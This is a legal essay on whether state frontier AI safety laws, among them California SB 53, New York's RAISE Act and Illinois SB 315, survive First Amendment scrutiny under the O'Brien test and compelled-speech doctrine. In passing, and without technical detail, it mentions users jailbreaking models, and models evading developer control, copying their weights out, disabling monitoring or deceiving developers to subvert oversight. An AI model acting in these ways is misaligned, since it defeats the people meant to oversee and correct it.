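# Are frontier AI safety duties "unrelated to the suppression of free expression"?

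## The O'Brien test and why dangerous AI outputs raise it

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the same limit binds the states. Courts have never read those words as a ban on every law that makes speaking harder. A noise ordinance makes it harder to hold a concert, and a business tax leaves a newspaper with less money to print. Courts sort laws by how they affect speech, and a law's category largely determines how much the government must prove to defend it.

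American legislators have begun to place duties on the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge, which statutes usually define by the amount of computing power used to train them. A typical duty requires the developer to test a model for severe risks, or to write and follow a protocol for reducing them, known as a safety framework. These duties are meant to prevent physical or economic harms, such as an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, but a model would often contribute to such harms by producing text. Whether a duty survives in court may depend on whether the court sees it as a regulation of dangerous activity or of speech. Much of that argument is about whether the duty is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression", a phrase from a 1968 case about a burned draft card.

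### How courts sort laws that touch speech

Courts are most suspicious of content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its topic, idea or message. Most of these laws fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

A content-neutral law does not draw such distinctions or rest on the content of the speech. Courts give it intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the burden on speech. Law professor Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) illustrates the difference with music. A limit on loud noise burdens a punk band more than it burdens an orchestra playing Mozart, but the band can still play during the day, away from houses, or at a lower volume. A ban on punk rock applies at any time, place, or volume. It also requires officials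 to single out the music they dislike, which is the kind of power the First Amendment restricts most.

Some laws restrict speech as a side effect of regulating something else. Courts call this an incidental burden and review it under the O'Brien test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. Most regulations, such as fire codes, fall below this level of scrutiny, and the First Amendment usually plays no part in them.

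### A burned draft card

On 31 March 1966 David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their Selective Service registration certificates, the cards the government issued to men who had registered for the draft, on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. Several FBI agents and a sizable crowd watched, and some members of the crowd attacked the four men. An agent took O'Brien inside, where O'Brien said he had acted on his beliefs and had known he was breaking federal law. He later told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider the draft and the armed forces.

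The law already punished anyone who forged or altered a card, and only the year before, in 1965, Congress had extended it to anyone who knowingly destroyed or mutilated one. The federal appeals court struck the amendment down. Regulations already required men to carry their cards at all times, so the judges reasoned that the new offence could only be aimed at protesters who destroyed their cards in public.

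In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for a majority that reversed this ruling and reinstated O'Brien's conviction. Warren doubted that conduct becomes speech whenever the person engaging in it means to express an idea. He assumed for the sake of argument, though, that burning the card had enough communicative content to bring in the First Amendment, and then set out when the government may regulate conduct that mixes speech with something else. The regulation stands if it meets four conditions:

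1. It lies within the constitutional power of the government.
2. It furthers an important or substantial governmental interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

Warren easily found the first two parts of the test met. Congress has the power to raise armies, and the cards served administrative purposes. They proved that a man had registered, carried the number and address he needed to deal with his local draft board, reminded him to report a change of address, and made forgery easier to detect. On the fourth part, he saw no narrower way to preserve the cards than to ban their destruction.

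The amendment met the third condition because the harm it addressed did not depend on any message. It treated private and public burning alike, so O'Brien would have broken it by burning his card alone in his kitchen. Either way, the government lost a usable card. Warren contrasted *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the Court had struck down part of a statute that punished people for displaying a flag or badge in opposition to organised government. Without the message in *Stromberg*, there would have been no harm. Warren wrote that O'Brien's test does not apply where the government's interest "arises in some measure because the communication" is itself thought harmful. Read literally, "in some measure" covers even a law whose purpose is mostly unrelated to speech, if part of that purpose is related to it.

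The third condition therefore determines which test applies. A law that restricts more speech than necessary fails O'Brien's test, and the speaker wins. But if the government's interest lies in suppressing expression, O'Brien doesn't apply, and the court reviews the law as a regulation of expression, usually under strict scrutiny. The government can still win under that standard, but it has to prove much more.

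Two limits on the decision bear on AI. The Court refused to strike down the amendment on the basis of what a few members of Congress had said about protesters, so a challenger cannot rely on a legislator's unguarded remarks alone. Justice Harlan joined the opinion but wrote separately to reserve the rare case in which an "incidental" restriction entirely prevents a speaker from reaching a significant audience. He noted that O'Brien had plenty of other ways to make his point.

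### Finding the violation by reading the output

Suppose a statute bars frontier models from giving users expert help in making a pathogen. The rule exists to prevent deaths. Its drafters need not care what anyone believes about virology, and a user who reads the answer but never acts on it has injured nobody. So far the rule resembles the draft-card law.

Checking whether a model has broken a rule against dangerous outputs requires reading what it wrote. The 1965 amendment in *O'Brien* banned destroying draft cards, so a clerk could check a man's compliance by asking to see his card. An evaluator may have to distinguish two model answers that have the same length and come from the same computers but differ in meaning. One might explain how a virus spreads, and the other how to make it spread better.

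Salib gives a technical reason why safety rules cannot easily avoid this. A model's weights determine its responses, and they are numbers learned in training rather than rules written by the developer. On his account, nobody understands these numbers well enough to write a law that requires safe ones or prescribes training data that would guarantee them. Regulators have to let the developer train the model, examine its outputs and attach consequences to them, which might range from liability for a single answer to an order not to release the model.

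Salib also wants the rules to cover more than the worst outputs. Users regularly "jailbreak" models by finding prompts that get around the safety training. A model that readily explains how to make tear gas or rat poison may therefore explain how to make a nerve agent if prompted cleverly enough, so he wants regulators to be free to act on the milder answer. This makes sense as safety engineering, but the government would then be restraining a model because of words that could not cause a catastrophe, which makes the rule look less like a ban on a dangerous act.

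In O'Brien's case, Warren found that both the government's interest and the law's operation concerned only the noncommunicative side of what O'Brien did. The pathogen rule is different because the government's interest is in protecting lives, while the rule's operation depends on what the output means. The third condition mentions only the interest, which favours the government. A developer can answer from the *Stromberg* passage that written instructions do harm only because somebody reads and understands them, so the interest arises at least "in some measure" from the communication. Both readings are reasonable, and the opinion does not choose between them because O'Brien's case did not raise the problem.

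Some dangerous outputs don't raise this problem. If an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) breaks into a hospital's network by itself, the damage doesn't depend on anyone understanding the output, and Warren's reasoning applies fairly easily. The hard cases are outputs that a person reads and then uses.

### Is there any protected speech to burden?

O'Brien's test applies only if a rule about outputs burdens somebody's protected speech. If it does not, the government's position is stronger still. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). An undercover deputy sheriff had seen customers engage in sexual acts inside an adult bookshop in Kenmore, New York, and men there had offered him sex for money. A public health statute let a court close a building for a year if it was used for prostitution. New York's highest court applied O'Brien's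 test and blocked the closure. It found that the closure met the first three conditions but failed the fourth, because an injunction against the illegal acts would have worked without stopping the sale of books.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, thought the state court should not have applied O'Brien's test. He reasoned that the sexual acts expressed nothing, and that a sanction does not become a speech regulation just because the person sanctioned also sells books. Every penalty burdens speech in some way, as when prison keeps a thief from addressing a public meeting.

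Burger left First Amendment review in place for two situations. One is where conduct with a significant expressive element drew the penalty to begin with, as in O'Brien's case. The other is where a law about nonexpressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota had done with a tax on large purchases of newsprint and ink that fell almost entirely on newspapers. (He added that a bookseller who could prove that the prosecutor used the nuisance law as a pretext might have a claim of selective prosecution.)

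A state defending a frontier AI law would want its pathogen rule treated like New York's nuisance statute in Arcara, but Burger's two exceptions are an obstacle. The first applies if a model's answer has a significant expressive element, because the answer is what draws the penalty. Under the second, developers can argue that a statute covering only large language models singles out a medium of expression, much as Minnesota singled out newspapers. Both arguments depend on whether the output, or the model itself, is anybody's speech, and scholars disagree sharply about that.

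Salib argues that AI outputs are nobody's speech. A model has no constitutional rights. Its developer builds a system able to produce almost any statement, including opinions the developer would reject, so the output expresses the developer's thoughts no more than a child's remarks express her parents'. The output doesn't express the user's thoughts either, because she asks a question to get something she has not already thought of. Companies have speech rights only through the people who make them up, so a company has no protection for words that no human spoke.

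Salib still thinks the First Amendment limits what the government may do. People have a First Amendment interest in listening, even to speakers who have no such rights themselves (his model is foreigners abroad), and in using tools that help them speak. Laws about listening or tools burden speech indirectly and receive intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. On this view the O'Brien question remains open, but in a form that favors the government. The pathogen rule regulates a source or a tool, and the dispute is whether the interest behind it really is preventing deaths. Salib also uses the zoning of adult theatres to argue that a rule can refer to content and still count as content-neutral, which is more contested.

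In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further, arguing that a language model has no intention to communicate, so its outputs are not speech and users have at most a weak right to receive them. Taken to its conclusion, this argument leads to Arcara and no First Amendment review. They concede that protection may attach when a developer directs a model to produce a particular output, but insist that an insignificant filter is not enough. This concession could be large, because developers now put a good deal of work into shaping how their models answer.

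Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson took the opposite view in a 2023 essay. By Salib's account, they suggest that in many common cases the outputs will be the speech of the model's creators, and often the protected speech of the company that owns it. The pathogen rule would then restrict speech directly, and the government could not easily describe the burden as incidental. Salib fears that even the best safety rules would then struggle under strict scrutiny or the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under *Brandenburg*, the government may punish speech that encourages crime only if the speaker directed it at producing imminent lawless action and it was likely to succeed. That test requires proof of a state of mind, which is hard to apply to a machine.

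In *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold argues that the First Amendment can protect AI outputs without a human author for each one. He relies partly on editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as expressive, and Barthold sees the same kind of choice in how a developer selects training data and designs guardrails. He also relies on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made addressees return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law violated the addressees' rights. Barthold concludes that most current proposals to regulate AI are content-based and fail strict scrutiny. He mainly has in mind bans on expert advice from chatbots and on AI companions for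 minors, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to a duty to test for catastrophic risks.

Salib and Barthold both give weight to the listener but reach opposite conclusions. *Lamont* is awkward for Salib, because the government lost that case even though the foreign publisher's rights played no part in the decision. A defender of his position could reply that the postcard rule singled out political propaganda, so the government was objecting to ideas, whereas the pathogen rule applies regardless of the ideas expressed. That may well be right, but it is an argument about *O'Brien*'s third condition, which the government still has to address even if the output is treated as something people listen to.

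*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, by the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), draws a different division by classifying each component of an AI system. The algorithms are instructions, and appeals courts have reviewed laws against spreading instructions (for tax evasion, making illegal drugs and contract killing) under O'Brien's test. But the weights encode a vast body of human expression that people selected and arranged, so he calls a large language model "pure speech" and would apply strict scrutiny to any law that targets its size, development or dissemination.

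Paradis regards the status of outputs as largely unsettled, but he thinks existing doctrine would support a ban on AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs. On his view, the pathogen rule might therefore fare better than a limit on releasing the weights of a dangerous model, although one would usually expect the opposite because the limit on release doesn't mention a forbidden subject.

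Salib, with Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, has argued the contrary about weights, because machines produce them and no human can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the etchings on a compact disc either. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a disc player reproduces a recording somebody made, while what weights produce depends on the prompt. His point about editorial judgment is harder to dismiss, because somebody chooses the training data, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts will answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's.

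Case law on computer code suggests that regulating something that counts as speech can still satisfy the third condition. Atkinson and colleagues recount *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that source code is expressive but applied only intermediate scrutiny to export controls on encryption software, because the controls addressed what the code did. Another appeals court reasoned similarly in 2022 about a statute against circumventing copy protection. This reasoning helps a government that wants to regulate weights or malicious code by function. It helps less with the pathogen rule, because laboratory instructions take effect by informing a reader, not by running on a computer.

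In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway, one of the first judges to face the question of whether a language model's output is speech, declined to answer it. Megan Garcia alleged that the company's chatbots had pushed her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, to kill himself, and the company sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds. The Associated Press (2025) reported the outcome as a rejection of that defence "at least for now". Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why a language model's words were speech. The company had compared its chatbots with video games and social media, which the First Amendment does protect, but had not shown how they were alike. Conway drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves moderation to a language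 model has made any human expressive choice.

Free speech advocates have criticised the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from an organisation that litigates for free expression, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) faults the judge's reluctance to treat the chatbot's words as speech. Barthold, another critic, records that the case later settled. The ruling therefore remains a single trial judge's provisional view, reached before any evidence was presented. A state could cite it to support an Arcara argument, though not with much confidence.

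Another part of Conway's order may last longer. She let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age checks, and not from the ideas or expressions within it. Her distinction is close to the one Warren drew between the draft card and the protest, and it works well for design duties unrelated to subject matter. It helps little with the pathogen rule, because the alleged defect there is that the model gives a certain kind of answer.

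A court can reach O'Brien's third condition without deciding whether AI outputs are protected speech. Warren assumed that burning a draft card was expressive enough to involve the First Amendment and then decided the case. A judge reviewing a frontier AI statute can likewise assume that a rule about outputs burdens someone's protected interest in speaking or listening. If the statute then meets all four conditions, it survives without a ruling on that question, unless its text makes it content-based on its face under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). A legislature that instead assumes outputs have no protection has mainly Conway's order as judicial support.

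## Separating duties to act from duties to speak

How much of the O'Brien argument applies to a frontier AI law depends on what the law requires a developer to do. These statutes can combine duties as different as running a test in the developer's own laboratory, securing model weights, withholding a product, keeping a written commitment, and posting a document on a website. O'Brien's test deals with conduct that carries some expression. It offers little help with a duty to publish, which is an order to speak, so a court would do better to consider each duty separately before choosing a test.

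### Three state laws on one template

Three states have enacted comprehensive frontier AI safety laws. California was first with Senate Bill 53, approved on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its provisions take effect in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

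Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Many of their provisions match almost word for word, so the reasoning of a First Amendment ruling on one law would probably apply to the others.

All three define their coverage by the amount of computation used in training and by the developer's revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

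These thresholds do not refer to language or any subject. That helps a state answer the argument, drawn from *Arcara*, that the law singles out a medium of expression, since a foundation model might produce images or control signals instead of prose. The argument remains viable, however, because the best-known models of this size are chatbots.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in these laws depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". The archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California definition, which New York and Illinois adopted in nearly identical words. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single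 incident, and a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

1. giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
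3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item, which covers the pathogen rule discussed earlier, is the one most plainly about information passing from a model to a person. The item on autonomous crime mostly concerns what a model does by itself, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Words can matter there too, because the statute counts theft by false pretence, which a model could commit by lying to a bank employee to get her to send money. A model that evades control might copy its weights to an outside server without saying anything to anyone.

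The list does not include misinformation, hate speech, political bias or emotional harm to users, which makes these laws harder to portray as censorship than many other proposals to regulate AI.

The definition then excludes three things. The most important exclusion for free speech covers information in a model's output that the public could already find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". A model that repeats a published textbook chapter therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the statute, even if the chapter is dangerous. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is another foundation model. The other two exclusions cover lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

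Both sides can use the public-access exclusion. A state can cite it as evidence that the legislature was concerned with the danger a model adds and was not trying to keep a subject from the public. A developer can reply that nobody can apply the exclusion without reading the output and comparing it with what is already public. The legislature also called the model's output "information", which makes it harder for a state to argue that outputs are not speech. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* provides the test for whether such a definition is content-based.

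### What the enacted laws require

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", the statutes' name for a safety framework. In California it must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter and requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them. The topics include:

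- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them;
- the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased weights against theft or tampering;
- the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

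The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redaction and keep the original for five years.

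Other information goes only to the government. Large developers send a state agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": theft of or tampering with the weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws.

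The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's management of it, except good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. California and Illinois add protections for employees who report dangers.

Illinois goes further than the other two states on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030,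 but the enacted text does not require them.

In New York and Illinois, large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
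| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, which apply when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. Illinois also penalizes failing to have the audit done. No state lists producing a dangerous output or releasing a dangerous model as a violation. A company that released a model able to explain how to make a nerve agent would owe a penalty only if it had also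 committed one of the listed violations.

### What SB 1047 would have required

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did address dangerous releases directly. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorised access, build the ability to shut it down completely, and put a safety and security protocol in place. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if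 an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or "other grave harms" of similar severity. Its cyberattack clause covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 has neither the reference to instructions nor the catch-all. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so that item doesn't cover an attack by a human hacker who follows a model's written advice. The change removed instructions for cyberattacks from the definition and left weapons assistance as the part most exposed to a free-speech challenge.

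Newsom objected to SB 1047 on policy grounds. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. A litigant could reuse the first objection against the enacted laws, which kept a computing threshold, because a poor fit between a law's coverage and the danger it addresses counts against the government under any heightened scrutiny. The state could respond with the findings of SB 53, in which the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and acknowledged that their models might need further legislation later.

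The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan federal bill in the House, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for the data used to train high-impact models. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the bill as covering disclosure of how developers train their models, including where the data comes from. The bill therefore raises the same compelled-speech questions as the state laws, but not the questions about testing or release.

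### Duties to test and secure

The duties in these laws, and in SB 1047, fall into four kinds: to test and secure a model, to safeguard or withhold it, to write and follow a protocol, and to publish and report. A single subsection often contains more than one kind.

Testing and security duties are the easiest to defend under O'Brien. A law that requires a developer to protect its weights from theft does not restrict what the developer may say. Even if Paradis is right that weights are "pure speech", the interest in preventing theft does not depend on what they express, so the state can meet O'Brien's third condition with little difficulty.

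A duty to test is nearly as straightforward. Employees or contractors prompt the model in private, record what it does and compare the result with a threshold. The developer loses time and money but can still release the model and say whatever it likes about it. Any burden on its expression is incidental in the ordinary sense of the word.

Testing whether a model will help with weapons requires reading what it writes, so even this duty depends partly on the meaning of the text. But the duty to test doesn't itself penalise bad answers, and a developer that finds one has still complied. The state's case is even stronger for risks that arise inside the company. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and when a model disables its own monitoring on a company server, there is no public audience whose access to speech a court would need to protect.

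O'Brien's fourth condition could matter more here than the third. SB 1047's record-keeping rule required enough detail for a third party to replicate the tests, and a developer might argue that this is more detail than the rule's purpose requires. But a court applying O'Brien would ask how much the rule restricts expression, and the restriction is small because the records would not be published.

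### Duties to safeguard or withhold

An order to add safeguards, or to hold a model back until it is safer, affects expression much more. The clearest example is SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which is still the natural template for a legislature that wants to regulate safety directly and not just require disclosure.

O'Brien is the appropriate starting point because releasing a model is an act with consequences beyond any message. The weights, or access to a running system, give users a tool that can write code, operate software and carry out other tasks. The state can describe the ban as a rule about distributing a hazardous product, and argue that it would also apply to a model that could run a cyberattack but never produced a sentence in English.

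The developer replies that the ban blocks all of the model's answers, most of which are harmless. That comes close to the case Justice Harlan left open in *O'Brien*, in which a speaker is cut off from its audience. The developer could still publish its views on any subject, but users could not ask this model anything. The strength of this objection depends on whether users lose only a source and a tool, as Salib argues, or the company loses its own speech, as Volokh, Lemley and Henderson suggest.

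The reason for a ban also matters more than the reason for a testing requirement. If a regulator blocks a model because its weights are poorly guarded, the government's interest is unrelated to the model's output. If the regulator blocks it because its output explains how to culture a pathogen, the government has to show that the harm comes from the pathogen and not from the communication. A court would still begin with O'Brien in both cases, but in the second the government might not be able to keep the court from moving to a stricter test.

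None of the three enacted laws contains an express duty of this kind. The closest is the requirement that a company describe how it reviews its mitigations before deciding to deploy. A company could satisfy that by describing a fairly permissive review, but a framework is defined as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which suggests that a document with no mitigation would not be enough.

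### Duties to write and follow a protocol

The statutes address writing a framework and following it in the same sentence. Writing it is a duty to speak, but following it mostly requires action, such as running the evaluations it promises, restricting access to weights, and convening the committee that signs off on a release. The penalty for a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is for not following it. A company is penalized for skipping a test it had committed to run, just as a factory might be penalized for ignoring its own fire plan.

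Following a protocol is therefore conduct, and O'Brien is the natural test if any First Amendment review applies. The content of the commitment can complicate this. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to deploy a model that gives expert-level weapons assistance until it has trained the model to refuse such requests. Enforcing that commitment would have the same effect as SB 1047's ban on release, and the state would be penalising a company for letting a model answer certain questions.

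The difference is that each law fixes the topics of the framework but leaves the thresholds and remedies to the developer, so a state can say that it never decided which answers a model may give. This argument is good but incomplete, because the state did require the company to make a commitment and defined the risk that the commitment must address. A developer could also argue that it would have promised less if the law had let it stay silent. SB 53's findings help the state here because they record that the major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily, which makes it harder for those companies to claim that the law made them say something they would not have said otherwise.

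The design also has a drawback for safety. Since the penalty depends on the company's own commitments, a cautious legal department has a reason to keep them vague. New York's wording requires detail, which reduces that incentive but prescribes more of what the company must write.

Illinois's audit requirement combines duties to act with a duty to publish. The auditor inspects the company's conduct to check whether it did what the law and its own framework required. The company must then post a summary of the findings and a redacted report on its website, including any material deviations. A court could uphold the inspection requirement and still question the publication requirement.

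### Duties to publish and report

A law that makes a company publish something compels speech, and compelled speech has its own tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI describe three.

Strict scrutiny is the default, because a law that dictates what someone must say is usually content-based. The other two standards apply to commercial speech, which includes advertising and some other information about products and transactions.

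The intermediate test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising that promoted electricity use. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set the most lenient test for required disclosures. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising contingency fees without mentioning that a client who lost might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a required disclosure is constitutional if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most of the disclosure laws they review under this test.

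O'Brien's third condition has almost no bearing on a state's order that a company post its risk assessments. Such an order burdens speech directly, and it would be a mistake for the state to defend it as a regulation of conduct that burdens speech only incidentally. The dispute is about whether the disclosure is commercial, and then about how factual and uncontroversial it is.

Each of those questions has become harder for governments. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to disclose information about their services. It refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the disclosures concerned abortion, a controversial subject. Lower courts have since had to decide how much controversy makes *Zauderer* inapplicable. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's requirement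 that retailers notify customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the notice did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political dispute. Later, courts in the circuit struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer challenging a required disclosure about it would cite the cancer cases.

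In one respect, SB 53 is easier for the state to defend than the cancer warnings, which required businesses to display a warning they thought was wrong. SB 53 requires a company to summarise assessments carried out under its own framework. A company that finds little risk can say so, and the ban on misleading statements does not prevent this if the statement is reasonable and made in good faith.

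#### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The most serious obstacle to the state's position is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision. California had required social media companies to report on how they moderated content, using categories the state had chosen. The trial court accepted the law under *Zauderer*. On appeal, the panel held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It objected that the law made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", among them hate speech, racism and misinformation. The panel suggested, however, that a state could require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

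Under that suggestion, a frontier AI law's publishing duty looks like the kind the panel thought acceptable if a framework counts as an existing policy that the state merely requires a company to reveal. That description fits companies that published frameworks before SB 53 well, but it fits less well for a developer that had no framework until the law made it write one. The subject also differs, because assistance with nerve agents isn't politically contested in the way that definitions of hate speech are.

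A second Ninth Circuit decision from the same year, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be a closer match. It concerned a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The court again applied strict scrutiny, because the law required businesses "to opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. A developer can argue that SB 53 likewise requires it to identify a risk, give an opinion on it, and explain what it is doing about it. The state's best reply is that every report in *NetChoice* was an opinion about speech, because the risk was that children would encounter certain content, while SB 53 concerns risks of death and property damage. However, weapons assistance also leads to those harms through something a person reads.

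#### *X.AI v. Bonta*

The leading test of an AI disclosure law is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, to California's AB 2013. The statute requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners and approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The company sued on 29 December 2025, just before the law took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California denied the request on 4 March 2026.

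Because AB 2013 dictates what a developer must publish, Bernal began by treating it as likely content-based. Ninth Circuit precedent then called for strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial, and he found that it probably was commercial. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy with long extracts from the opinion, sets out his reasons. A disclosure can be commercial without proposing a sale if it informs people about "actual or potential" transactions, and a summary of training data helps customers decide which model to use or rely on. For example, someone choosing a model for medical questions might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

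xAI argued that California was really trying to influence the views its models express, by exposing data that the state considered biased. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labour federation supporting the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated or censored a model on the basis of its data.

Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. But he applied *Central Hudson*, the commercial-speech test less favorable to the state, because the Supreme Court had made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. By his account, xAI had itself proposed *Zauderer* for this part of the case. He thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally too weak an interest, and he left open whether the state needed all twelve topics.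 He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

The ruling is a provisional win for California, but its value as precedent is limited because, like Conway's order in *Garcia*, it came from a single trial judge on an early record. AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal. As of early October, the Ninth Circuit had not ruled, and argument was expected in November 2026.

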